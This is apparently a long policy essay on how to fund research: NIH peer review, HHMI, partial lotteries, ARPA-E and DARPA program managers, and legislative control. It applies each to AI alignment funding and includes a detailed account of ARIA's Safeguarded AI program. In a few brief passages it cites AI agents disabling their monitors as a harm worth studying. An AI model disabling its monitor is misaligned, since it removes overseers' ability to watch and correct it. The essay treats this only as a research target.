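The reviewers who understand a proposal best often work on the same problem and may want it to get more money. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, set out to measure the effects of both reviewers' expertise and their bias at NIH.

In her 2013 draft, Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent panel members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones, but the two groups have similar scientific records. She kept the total number of citing reviewers the same because good scientists get cited more and may also write better proposals.

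She also needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. NIH applicants often propose research that is already well under way, so she looked for papers they published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. She measured each proposal's quality by the citations to those papers.

In the draft, each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 percent, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality did. The panels also judged applicants better when at least one permanent member was close to them, with a correlation between quality and the panel's decisions that was more than 50 percent higher. On balance, these members' knowledge improved decisions slightly more than their bias worsened them. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science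 gets funded?* (2017) gives the published estimate that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3 percent.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found that evaluators were biased against proposals close to their own expertise. The researchers ran a real grant competition at an American medical school and randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 evaluators, which gave 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Neither side knew the other's identity. The evaluators closest to a proposal's subject scored it about 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant ones did, probably because experts notice more flaws.

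The settings may explain the contrast. Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were and could argue for them in a meeting, whereas the evaluators at the medical school worked alone and scored anonymous proposals. An expert might well find more faults in a colleague's proposal and still speak up for the field in front of outsiders. The results from Boudreau and colleagues suggest that a fund should give every proposal a similar mix of close and distant reviewers, so that none loses simply because the only person who understood it was harder to please.

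The selection formula can show when biased experts are worth keeping. Suppose that the scores of outsider panels have a correlation of 0.30 with proposal quality and that experts raise it to 0.45, the same proportional gain that Li found. A fifth of the proposals come from the experts' own school of thought, and the experts add a fixed amount to the scores of these proposals regardless of quality. The success rate is again 7.5 percent.

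| Panel | Correlation with quality | Added to favored scores | Average quality of funded projects | Share of grants to the favored fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders only | 0.30 | Nothing | 0.57 | 20% |
| Unbiased experts | 0.45 | Nothing | 0.85 | 20% |
| Biased experts | 0.45 | 1 standard deviation | 0.76 | 59% |
| Strongly biased experts | 0.45 | 2 standard deviations | 0.55 | 91% |

On average quality alone, the experts are worth keeping until their bias reaches about 1.9 standard deviations, which is very large. But if capable outsiders are available, so that excluding the experts would only lower the correlation from 0.45 to 0.42, exclusion becomes the better choice at a bias of 0.8 standard deviations. A fund therefore needs to consider both how biased an expert is and how much worse its panel would be without them.

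With a bias of one standard deviation, the average project is still much better than outsiders would have chosen, but one school of thought receives 59 percent of the grants (last column). This might be tolerable in a mature field with many funders. In alignment, where nobody knows which approach will work, a fund that backs mostly one school is making a large bet that its officials may not have intended.

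Hostility is even harder to detect from the quality of the funded work alone. Suppose the experts have no favorites but take one standard deviation off the scores of a fifth of the proposals, perhaps because the research would embarrass their employers. The average quality of funded work falls by less than 4 percent, from 0.85 to 0.82, but the penalized proposals win only one or two of the 60 grants, instead of the 12 they would have won under fair scoring.

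NIH already barred reviewers from discussing or voting on applications from their coauthors, advisers, students and colleagues, so Li measured the effect of shared scientific interests among the reviewers who remained eligible. Her result does not cover financial conflicts of interest, and nothing in the NIH data suggests that a frontier lab employee's knowledge would outweigh the bias such a conflict could create.

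### Novel proposals and mixed reviews

Scientists often complain that panels prefer safe projects. In the medical school experiment, a little novelty raised a proposal's scores, but the most novel proposals scored lower. This effect was about as large as the effect of a proposal's closeness to the evaluator's own field. Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that very novel proposals may actually be worse on average.

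The way panels combine scores may add to the problem. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) notes that agencies typically use a simple average and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. On a ten-point scale, a proposal scored 7, 7 and 7 ties with one scored 10, 9 and 2, even though the first is probably competent and the second may be a breakthrough or a mistake.

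Discussion tends to break such ties against the second proposal. In experiments with 369 evaluators and 97 projects, *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* found that evaluators were more likely to lower their scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. The reviewer who gave a 2 is therefore likely to lower the others' scores by more than they raise that reviewer's.

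Li and Agha's results, by contrast, are hard to reconcile with a strong preference for dull work, because panel scores predicted the most highly cited papers better than they predicted citations in general. But the data include only funded grants, so the results can't show whether panels rejected the most radical ideas.

A fund can guard against the danger cheaply by looking at the spread of scores as well as the average. It could set aside a tenth of its money for proposals that at least one reviewer rated outstanding and none showed to be unworkable. Reviewers would then have to say whether a low score meant "this cannot work" or "I doubt this will work".

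### Choosing people instead of projects

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to support three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the grant on it anyway. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work won him a share of the Nobel Prize in 2007.

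Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, use this story to introduce a comparison between NIH and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit. HHMI chooses scientists instead of projects. It supports them for about five years, usually renews them at least once, and is lenient about failure at the first review. Scientists it drops get two more years of funding while they look for another source. NIH grants typically ran for three to five years and paid for specified work, and NIH was much less forgiving at renewal.

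The study compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who mostly depended on NIH. After weighting the second group to resemble the first, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the appointment led scientists to publish 39 percent more papers overall and 96 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent. The appointees also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

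The comparison can't show that freedom alone caused the difference. Howard Hughes also gave its scientists generous budgets, prestige and regular contact with one another. It picked them for their promise, and weighting can only adjust for what the researchers could observe. But selection alone would not obviously produce more flops, so the incentives probably explain part of the result.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute uses peer review, with senior scientists choosing the appointees and judging their renewals. They judge whether someone has done excellent work and is likely to do more, rather than whether a given experiment will succeed, which may be harder to predict. The renewal review takes only six weeks and considers five papers.

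Backing proven scientists, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does, would suit the slow theoretical part of alignment, where a plan for year three is mostly guesswork. The Alignment Project does nearly the opposite, making monthly payments against milestones. But Howard Hughes chooses among established scientists with long records, and many people in alignment have worked on it for only a few years. A similar fund for alignment would mostly back people who are already well known in a small field, many of whom have worked at frontier labs. It could limit this by counting achievements in mathematics, statistics or computer security as evidence of talent.

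### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't rank the good proposals, a fund could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the fund draws the winners at random from the rest. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH might do this within the top 20 percent. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for some exploratory grants, and the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation are among the funders that have since adopted one, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).

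The selection formula can be used to calculate how much project quality a fund loses by using a lottery. Suppose a fund can support 7.5 percent of its applicants and draws them at random from the top 20 percent. The average quality of its projects is then 1.40*r*, instead of the 1.89*r* it would get by funding the top 7.5 percent. If *r* is 0.45, the fund loses 0.22 standard deviations, about a quarter of the gain from peer review. If *r* is only 0.19, it loses 0.09. A lottery is therefore a good idea only if the fund's reviewers are poor at ranking applicants.

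Lotteries remove only part of the bias in peer review, because the bias still affects which proposals enter the draw. If experts added one standard deviation to the scores of a favored fifth of the proposals, a lottery among the top 20 percent would cut that group's share of the grants from 59 to 46 percent, still more than twice its fair share of 20 percent.

A plain lottery can also fund a proposal that every reviewer considered worse than one that lost, which is hard to defend. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* treats this as a basic flaw of the usual design. The obvious remedy is to fund the few clear winners outright and draw lots only among proposals that the reviewers couldn't separate. This also fits the finding that NIH panels could recognize the top 2 percent.

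Some funders have drawn lots before peer review. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a study of a German program in which this approach was associated with a higher representation of women and lower estimated costs. Those are real benefits, but they are little evidence of whether the research was any better. A lottery before review also gives up what reviewers do best, spotting proposals with serious flaws.

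### What carries over to alignment

Reviewers' ability to predict which projects will succeed should also be limited in alignment, and it is probably weaker than in medicine. NIH panels read long applications from scientists who had already done much of the work, whereas the Alignment Project's first stage relied on short expressions of interest. Medical researchers also share standards for a good experiment, while alignment researchers disagree about whether whole approaches can work. An *r* of 0.19 may therefore overestimate how well alignment reviewers can predict success from a first reading, although they could do better after a long conversation with the applicant.

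The field has too few reviewers for the simplest improvement, which is to get more reviews of every proposal. Ten reviews for each of 800 proposals would mean 8,000 reviews, or 53 per person if 150 people were qualified to write them. Three reviews per proposal would cut that to 16. A fund could then ask for seven more reviews of only the 100 or so proposals near the cutoff, which would bring the total to about 21 per person. That is still a lot of unpaid work for people the field needs to do research, so the fund should pay them.

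Researchers from neighboring fields could do much of the reviewing. A complexity theorist can check the argument in a proposal about debate, and a statistician can judge a method for estimating rare failures, even if neither has worked on alignment. They are also less likely than alignment researchers to have a stake in which school of thought wins. But they may not know whether an idea has already failed inside a lab or whether it matters for the newest models.

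A fund can get that knowledge without giving lab employees a vote. It can send them specific written questions, such as whether an experiment is feasible on a current model or whether someone has already tried it, and show the answers to the applicant, who may know better. The panel then scores the proposal. A biased expert can still describe a feasible experiment as hopeless, but the applicant can answer that claim, so it does less damage than a low score that nobody has to explain.

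The lack of an agreed measure of quality is harder to solve. The NIH studies could measure quality by citations because medicine is large and most of its researchers have no stake in any one grant. In alignment, a few labs and nonprofits produce much of the literature, so citation counts may mostly reflect those organizations' interests. A fund could instead wait three years, then ask outside researchers to judge the finished projects without seeing the original panel's scores.

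This would also let the fund find out how good its reviewers are, if it supports some proposals they ranked lower. It could draw lots among the proposals near the cutoff, follow all the winners, and compare those the panel had preferred with those it hadn't. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations reliably, a study needs about 175 projects in each group, and the Alignment Project made 60 awards. Several funds would have to pool their results and agree on a shared scoring form before the first round, because nobody can reconstruct a reviewer's honest opinion after the research has succeeded or failed.

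## Choosing projects through agency program managers

An agency with a practical mission can leave the choice of projects to peer review, as NIH mostly does. People arguing over research funding often set mission agencies against peer review, but they should instead compare panels whose scores largely settle who gets the money with officials who are free to overrule the scores.

Peer review and selection by program managers grew out of the same practice. In the 1940s, when a grants manager at the Office of Naval Research received a proposal at the edge of his knowledge, he would mail a copy to a colleague and telephone for an opinion, but he still made the decision himself. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, cite these informal second opinions as the origin of American peer review for grants. Political pressure later led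 other federal agencies to give reviewers more power over decisions, but DARPA left that power with its staff.

### How the DARPA model works

DARPA hires scientists and engineers as program managers for a few years and lets them choose what to fund. They may ask outside experts for advice but don't have to follow it. In 2007 Congress authorized a similar agency in the Department of Energy, the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which calls its managers program directors. ARPA-E offers the best evidence on how such officials choose, because it collects outside reviews of every full proposal.

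A program director begins with a technical goal that looks out of reach and a reason to think that research could now reach it. The goal of BEEST, an early ARPA-E program, was an electric car battery that cost $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the typical cost was $800 to $1,200. The agency publishes the goal and invites short concept papers, then encourages some applicants to write full proposals. Outside reviewers score these, and the applicants can reply to the criticism. The program director then recommends which proposals to fund (BEEST's director selected nine of 74), and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

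Winners negotiate a budget and milestones, and the program director follows the work closely. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes directors as having renewable three-year terms and wide freedom to set up and run programs. The law also makes them responsible for recommending when to restructure or end a project. They seem to have extended projects more than they cut them. Among projects that had finished by the end of 2015, the average length grew from a planned 2.2 years to 2.7, and the average award from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. These averages can hide some early cancellations.

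A manager can also change the goal. Kathleen Fisher, who worked at DARPA and now runs a similar British agency, gave an example in an interview with ARIA (2026). A DARPA manager trying to make synthetic blood realized that it wouldn't work, but saw that the same technology might produce vaccines much faster. He funded a small effort at Moderna, which later made one of the main Covid-19 vaccines. The example illustrates the value of a manager's discretion, although peer-reviewed NIH grants had supported some of the earlier discoveries that made such vaccines possible.

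Program managers serve short terms by design. Managers who will soon leave have little reason to build a record of safe choices, and ARIA (2026) argues that a deadline forces them to drop projects that aren't working. But a manager may leave just as slow theoretical work begins to produce results.

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) expect the model to work when the research serves a mission and the technology is young, at the stage when progress is slow but could soon speed up. The existing system of companies and funders should also be bad at developing that technology. The agency needs flexible administrative rules, and its program directors need real authority to design programs, choose projects and manage them.

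Alignment meets the conditions about the research fairly well because it has a mission, its methods are immature, and labs have weak incentives to do some of the work. But it has no agreed measure of success like BEEST's price target, so a manager can keep extending a failing program in good faith.

### What ARPA-E's directors did with their reviewers' scores

Goldstein and Kearney obtained ARPA-E's records for 1,216 full proposals to 33 programs from 2009 to 2015. The proposals had three reviews each on average, and the program directors selected 31 percent of them. The researchers identified the proposals that each program would have funded based on average review scores alone. If a program funded nine projects, for example, these were the nine highest-scoring proposals. The researchers called a project "promoted" if the director funded it even though it was not in this group.

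Directors had promoted 55 percent of the 165 finished projects, which cost $393 million in all. That share would have been zero if they had strictly followed the reviewers' scores, and about 69 percent if they had ignored the scores completely. The directors therefore gave the scores some weight but often overruled the reviewers.

ARPA-E's program managers tended to overrule reviewers in favor of proposals that at least one reviewer had scored highly. A low score from another reviewer did little to deter them. Suppose two proposals had the same average on ARPA-E's five-point scale, but one was scored 3.5 by all three reviewers and the other was scored 5, 3.5 and 2. Goldstein and Kearney's estimates imply that the second was 13 to 21 percentage points more likely to win, depending on the model. In panel discussions, by contrast, low scores tend to pull the others down.

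The directors also favored proposals that reviewers described as "creative", even over others with the same average score. That finding is shakier, because the word appeared in only 2 percent of reviews and was one of 15 the researchers tested. Even if none of the 15 words were related to selection, there would be about a 14 percent chance that at least one would pass a test as strict as the one "creative" passed.

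Interviews with staff suggested that program directors also wanted to cover several technical approaches. The BEEST program funded new battery materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium. A program's director can tell which proposals would fill a gap in it more easily than an outside reviewer who reads six of them.

Goldstein and Kearney found that promoted projects did about as well as the others on early results, which they measured by publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment. However, the sample is small. They estimate that promoted projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce at least one publication, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the true disadvantage could be as large as 20 points. When they ranked proposals by their lowest score instead of their average, promoted projects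 were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. That was one of only two clear differences in 15 comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

The study also can't show how the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected would have turned out. So the equal results could mean that the directors recognized merit the reviewers missed, or that neither the scores nor the directors could predict early results, in which case a lottery would have done just as well. Given how weakly NIH scores predict citations, the second explanation is hard to dismiss. Early results are also a poor measure of an agency that hopes for a few enormous successes decades later. Kearney has a stake in the subject too, since the paper discloses that he invests with a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

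Even so, the study weakens one common objection to discretion. The directors funded many projects that a panel would have rejected, with no obvious short-term loss to the agency.

Comparisons with other funders look better for ARPA-E but are harder to interpret. In a 2018 paper, Anna Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti compared its awards with those of other Department of Energy offices and, according to Goldstein and Kearney's summary, found high output of both patents and publications. A 2020 study found that start-ups funded by ARPA-E were more innovative than other clean-energy start-ups. But ARPA-E picks different topics from the other offices, attracts different applicants and supervises projects more closely. Any of these differences could explain its results, as could skill at choosing teams that would have done well with any funder.

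### Leaving the method to the applicants

A manager's thesis can define a problem and leave the solution open, or it can specify what researchers should build. The US Air Force has tried both in a program that awards research contracts to small firms. Its conventional competitions specify the technology it wants. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* cites a call to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which firms propose their own ideas.

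*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of winning each kind of award by comparing firms just above the cutoff in each competition with firms just below it. These firms had nearly the same scores, so later differences between them should mostly come from the award. Winning an open competition led to more patents, more venture capital and more defense contracts outside the small-business program. Winning a conventional one had no positive effect on new technology, but made a firm more likely to win further awards from the same program.

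This design accounts well for selection within each competition but less well for selection between the two kinds. According to Breaking Defense (2021), the open competitions attracted firms that were almost ten years younger and half the size, and fewer of them had worked with the Defense Department before. An award may simply do more for a young firm with few other customers. Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness matters apart from this difference. In an earlier version of the paper, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2021) report that winning also helped innovation in conventional competitions with less specific topics, which also suggests that openness matters.

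The Air Force study's lesson for a program manager is to specify the goal and leave the method open. An alignment manager could, for instance, ask for a way to estimate how often an agent disables its monitor without specifying the statistical technique. However, the study doesn't compare officials with panels, and small defense contractors are very different from alignment theorists.

### Larger studies of research money

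Three studies of much larger sums come closer to measuring the value of public research, but none isolates the effect of who chose the projects.

In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the contracts of the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development. They compared places and technologies that received more funding with those that received less, before and after the war. The places that received more produced more patents for decades, and their high-tech employment grew. The result shows that a large, directed program can have lasting effects. It is weaker evidence that the people in charge chose well, because they sent contracts to places with strong laboratories, and the sums were so large that other ways of choosing might also have worked.

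Peer review has also produced good results. NIH's panels rank applications by scientific field, but its institutes fund them by disease, so some combinations of field and disease get extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, used these differences to find that an additional $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. Because the paper compares research areas with more and less money, all of them under peer review, it can't show whether program managers would have produced more.

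In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied how federal research spending affected business productivity across the US economy. They identified large changes in five agencies' postwar research budgets that Congress made for reasons unconnected with the state of the economy, then traced productivity afterwards. They estimated a return of 150 to 300 percent on nondefense research and found no comparably clear gain from defense research. The defense result is weak evidence against DARPA, because most defense research money goes to developing weapons, whose value doesn't appear in business productivity, and DARPA spends only a small part of it. The nondefense total includes NASA and the Department of Energy, where officials make many of the choices, as well as NIH and NSF.

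### Safeguarded AI, a program manager's bet on proof

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is Britain's version of DARPA. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program is the closest thing to a test of this model in alignment research. The first program director was David Dalrymple, known as davidad, a software engineer who had spent five years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy.

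His thesis, published in early 2024, was that people could safely use powerful AI in places such as power grids if its work had to pass through a mathematical "gatekeeper". He also hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. Nora Ammann later took over the program. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised thesis of May 2026, describes the original plan and what became of it.

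The method has three parts. For a power grid, a world model would describe mathematically how demand, generators and power lines behave. A safety specification would state what is acceptable, perhaps a limit on how much an AI controller may add to the risk of a blackout. The AI would have to supply a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the controller meets the specification in that world model. Certificates can be very hard to find but are much easier to check. A small, trusted program can check them, so nobody has to trust the AI that found them.

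This approach gives a program manager a clear test of whether work is finished, because a checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. Most alignment research lacks such a test.

ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. Its theorists shared the goal of producing a single dissertation-length definition of the languages that everyone else in the program would use. In early 2025, ARIA offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for the software platform, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. That April, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on applications. Funding was most concentrated in machine learning. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) shows that ARIA wanted one team to lead that part with £18 million, which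 was almost a third of the whole budget.

### Three changes of course

ARIA never made the £18 million award. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the abilities he had planned to pay a team to develop. Shortly before the application deadline, he told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

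ARIA then canceled a planned second phase of applications in areas such as energy and medicine, though it let existing projects finish. The original plan had assumed that the most dangerous AI might never become openly available. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that progress ended up "falsifying the hypothesis". Applications would now focus on cybersecurity.

The last change was to the program's purpose. Ammann, who had helped run the program since before its launch, became director in 2026 when Dalrymple moved to an advisory role after almost three years. In her thesis, she moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools and dropped the idea that the program could help bring about an international agreement on gatekeepers in time. The new aim is to make society more resilient by using AI to produce software and hardware with proofs of correctness.

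Stopping the £18 million competition was probably right, because the labs were about to do much of the work at their own expense. To show how far general models have come, Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program without help, a task estimated to take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. A specialized system from a single £18 million team would have had trouble keeping up with general models.

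The decision also had drawbacks. Teams that were preparing applications lost their work, just as researchers did when AISI let its second round lapse. And the program moved away from alignment. By early December 2026, ARIA had put £22 million, more than a third of the total budget, into eight cybersecurity projects. One aim is to contain AI agents, which is close to alignment, but another is to protect the code on millions of Android phones. Ammann's program began as a way to make powerful AI safe, but it now partly depends on other people's success at that task because it needs reasonably reliable AI agents. She therefore lists as an open question whether alignment methods will keep working as models become more capable.

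No minister or legislator had to approve any of this. The original thesis made a political forecast as well as a technical one, that governments and labs might agree to keep powerful AI behind a gatekeeper. Dalrymple was well qualified to judge the mathematics but had no special advantage in predicting the politics.

### Results and criticism up to late 2026

The program's results so far are mostly intermediate. In September 2026 ARIA listed at least 11 theory projects as active and at least seven as closed, without saying which of the closed ones had ended as planned. Its main page features one application, a study of medicine supply chains. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how supplies move and is working with companies to turn these into usable tools. ARIA expects to finish the program at the end of 2027.

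The new direction has a precedent. In a DARPA program that Fisher led, verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. The obstacle was that the effort of writing proofs rose steeply with the size of the system. ARIA is betting that AI can remove that obstacle. If it does, the benefit could be large, but computer security will benefit first.

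The best-known criticism of the original thesis concerns the world model. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic argued that the approach moves the problem without solving it. A proof about a power grid is only as good as the mathematical description of the grid, so somebody still has to show that the description is accurate. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Ammann accepts part of this. She writes that as proofs multiply, trust comes to depend on specifications and assumptions, and part of the program studies how people can check those.

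Another exchange was about how much the method has to model. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* suggested that proving a strand of DNA safe would require simulating entire human bodies. A reader objected that the proposal was to check much narrower questions. Both have a point. Narrow questions are far easier to verify, but an AI system can do harm in ways nobody thought to ask about.

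Some critics called the approach vaporware. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replied that this was unfair so early, and that ARIA's projects should serve as tests. That was a reasonable reply, but the later changes make the results of those tests harder to interpret. In cybersecurity the "world" is mostly code and hardware, which people can describe exactly, so the objection about world models is much weaker there. Success would show that AI can produce useful proofs about software, but not that anyone can model a hospital or an economy well enough, which the original thesis needed.

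### When one manager's theory deserves the money

A manager with a thesis can make projects fit together. ARIA's theorists, programmers and security teams can use one another's work because one person planned for it. A panel that scores proposals separately would have trouble arranging this. But if the thesis is wrong, the projects all fail together.

How much this matters depends on whether partial work is useful. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fund is considering three theories of how to make AI safe, each with an independent 20 percent chance of being workable. A workable theory that gets the entire budget has a 60 percent chance of becoming a usable method. If partial results are useful on their own, a workable theory has a 35 percent chance with a third of the budget and a 50 percent chance with two-thirds. If the parts are of little use until most of them exist, those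 chances fall to 10 and 35 percent. The table shows the chance that the fund produces at least one usable method.

| Kind of research | Everything on one theory | A third on each theory | One theory at a time, dropping those that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate results | 12% | 20% | 24% |
| Interlocking parts | 12% | 6% | 19% |

In the last column, a manager spends a third of the budget on one theory, learns whether it is workable, and moves on if it isn't. This does best in both rows, but it assumes the manager always recognizes failure, which is hard for someone who may have spent five years on the idea. If the manager recognizes a failed theory only half the time and otherwise sticks with it to the end, the figures fall to 17 and 15 percent. Spreading the money is then better for separate results, but the manager is still much better for interlocking parts.

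Much alignment research consists of separate results. Work on test awareness, for example, is useful whether or not anyone makes progress on debate, so a fund loses little by supporting both through ordinary competition. A single manager is probably the better choice for work whose parts depend on each other. Half of a shared platform for mathematical proofs may be almost useless, and the same could be true of half of a large set of tests that several groups have to build to a common standard.

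Managers have less of a speed advantage in choosing projects than their supporters suggest. ARIA published its cybersecurity call in May 2026 and had eight projects by early December, so the choice may have taken almost as long as AISI's seven-month competition. ARIA was much faster at stopping work, ending an £18 million competition in two conversations. A panel that meets three times a year would have needed months to make the same decision, if it had the power to make it at all. Stopping quickly is valuable in alignment research because a new model can make a project pointless halfway through.

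The way ARIA stopped the competition also shows why a manager needs advice from people outside the program. Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that he could stop so late, and the suggestion came from a senior colleague who wasn't running the program. An alignment fund could make this routine by having an outsider who doesn't share the manager's theory ask every six months whether the program should continue. Ammann came from inside the program. Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, made part of her reputation with the same kind of mathematics, as Sifted notes in describing her work on provably secure software for military vehicles. Their expertise helps them judge the details, but neither is likely to be the first to doubt the approach.

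A larger fund could hire two or three managers with rival theses. Each program would be coherent, and a mistake in one wouldn't harm the others. The constraint is finding managers who are good enough to lead a field and willing to leave it for several years. In alignment, hiring them would take some of the few qualified researchers away from research.

Any fund that gives managers this freedom should copy ARPA-E and collect outside reviews that the managers don't have to follow. The fund can then see how often a manager overrules the experts, and which proposals the manager chooses instead. It could go further than ARPA-E by tracking the well-reviewed proposals its managers rejected, many of which will find money elsewhere. After a few years it would have some evidence on whether its managers knew better than its reviewers, which nobody has yet been able to establish for ARPA-E.

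## Direction by legislators

Review panels and program managers can spend only what a legislature provides, and legislators often want a say in how the money is spent. They can set a fund's total, specify topics, choose recipients or forbid certain research. Each power has a different record, so judging them separately is more useful than arguing for or against "political control" of science as a whole.

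### Setting the total

Congress recently rejected most of a president's proposed cut to science funding. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration asked to cut funding for a group of science agencies, mainly NASA and NSF, by 33 percent, to $22.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. HFES's *FY 2026 Appropriations and Federal Policy Outlook* (2026) reports that NSF's budget would have fallen by 57 percent. Figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* imply that Congress instead gave the same agencies about $33.2 billion, only 2 percent less than the year before.

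The president tried again for fiscal 2027, asking Congress to cut NSF's budget from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $7 billion and the Senate committee $8.83 billion, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The Senate committee also rejected the president's plan to close NSF's directorate for the social, behavioral and economic sciences. The House bill does not address that plan, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). In mid-November the two chambers were still negotiating under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

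Congress resisted partly out of self-interest. Every state has universities that depend on federal grants, so members of both parties have constituents to protect. A small alignment fund with grantees in a few states would have fewer defenders. Kilgore's plan to divide some research money among the states might have funded weaker projects, as Bush feared, but it would also have given the agency supporters in every state's delegation.

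Congress is worse at keeping total funding steady. It doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, and then let it fall behind inflation. Universities had hired scientists and built laboratories during the doubling, and the success rate for research grants fell from about 30 percent in 2003 to 20 percent in 2006. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen used this history to argue for smoother growth. The case for smooth growth is even stronger in alignment, because a burst of money would persuade people to change careers just before it ran out.

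### Naming topics

The National Cancer Act of 1971 is a famous case of Congress choosing a research topic. Campaigners led by the philanthropist Mary Lasker wanted an independent cancer agency modeled on NASA, and some members of Congress hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976. Many scientists objected to taking cancer research out of NIH. President Nixon signed a compromise that kept the National Cancer Institute in NIH but had the president appoint its director and let the institute send its budget request directly to the White House. The institute's budget roughly tripled in four years.

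There was no cure by 1976. The US death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. Much of that fall came from a decline in smoking, so nobody knows how much the Act contributed. In Weinberg's terms, Congress had judged the social value of the research correctly but could not make the field ready for rapid progress.

The extra money also expanded a program that looked for viruses that cause human cancer. In 1974 a committee led by the geneticist Norton Zinder criticized the program because a small group of insiders controlled much of its money, and some of them received contracts from it. The program found few such viruses. But research on animal tumor viruses led Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus to discover that normal cells carry genes that can cause cancer, and they won a Nobel Prize for this in 1989. Congress had specified a disease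 but not a method, which left room for a discovery that its members could not have requested.

The Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs, which the US Army manages, divide the work between legislators and reviewers more carefully. They grew out of a campaign by breast cancer patients. For fiscal 1993 Congress put $210 million for breast cancer research in the defense budget, because a budget agreement kept it from moving defense money to domestic programs. Congress still chooses the diseases and sets the amount for each one every year. Two panels of scientists and patients, on which the patients have full votes, then review the proposals. The first scores them for scientific merit, and the second chooses among the good ones according to the program's goals.

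Scientists worried that patients would lower the standard of review, but the evidence is reassuring. Yvonne Andejeski and colleagues (2002) found that counting the patients' votes in the breast cancer program's 1995 round left the final scores of about three-quarters of the proposals unchanged. This could also mean that patients add little when scoring individual projects. They probably have more influence when a program decides what kind of research to invite.

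Annual choices by Congress have made the programs unstable. For fiscal 2025 Congress cut their total from about $1.5 billion to $650 million, and several diseases, including kidney and pancreatic cancer, got nothing. In a 2016 review, the National Academies broadly approved of how the programs chose projects but urged them to plan further ahead, which is difficult when a program may have no money the next year.

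An alignment program could copy this division of labor, which is close to the one Kitcher recommended. Legislators would name a harm, such as AI agents disabling their monitors, and a mixed panel would choose the projects. It is less obvious who would take the patients' seats, since a misaligned system might harm almost anyone. Hospital managers, power grid operators and others who already depend on AI agents at work would be reasonable candidates.

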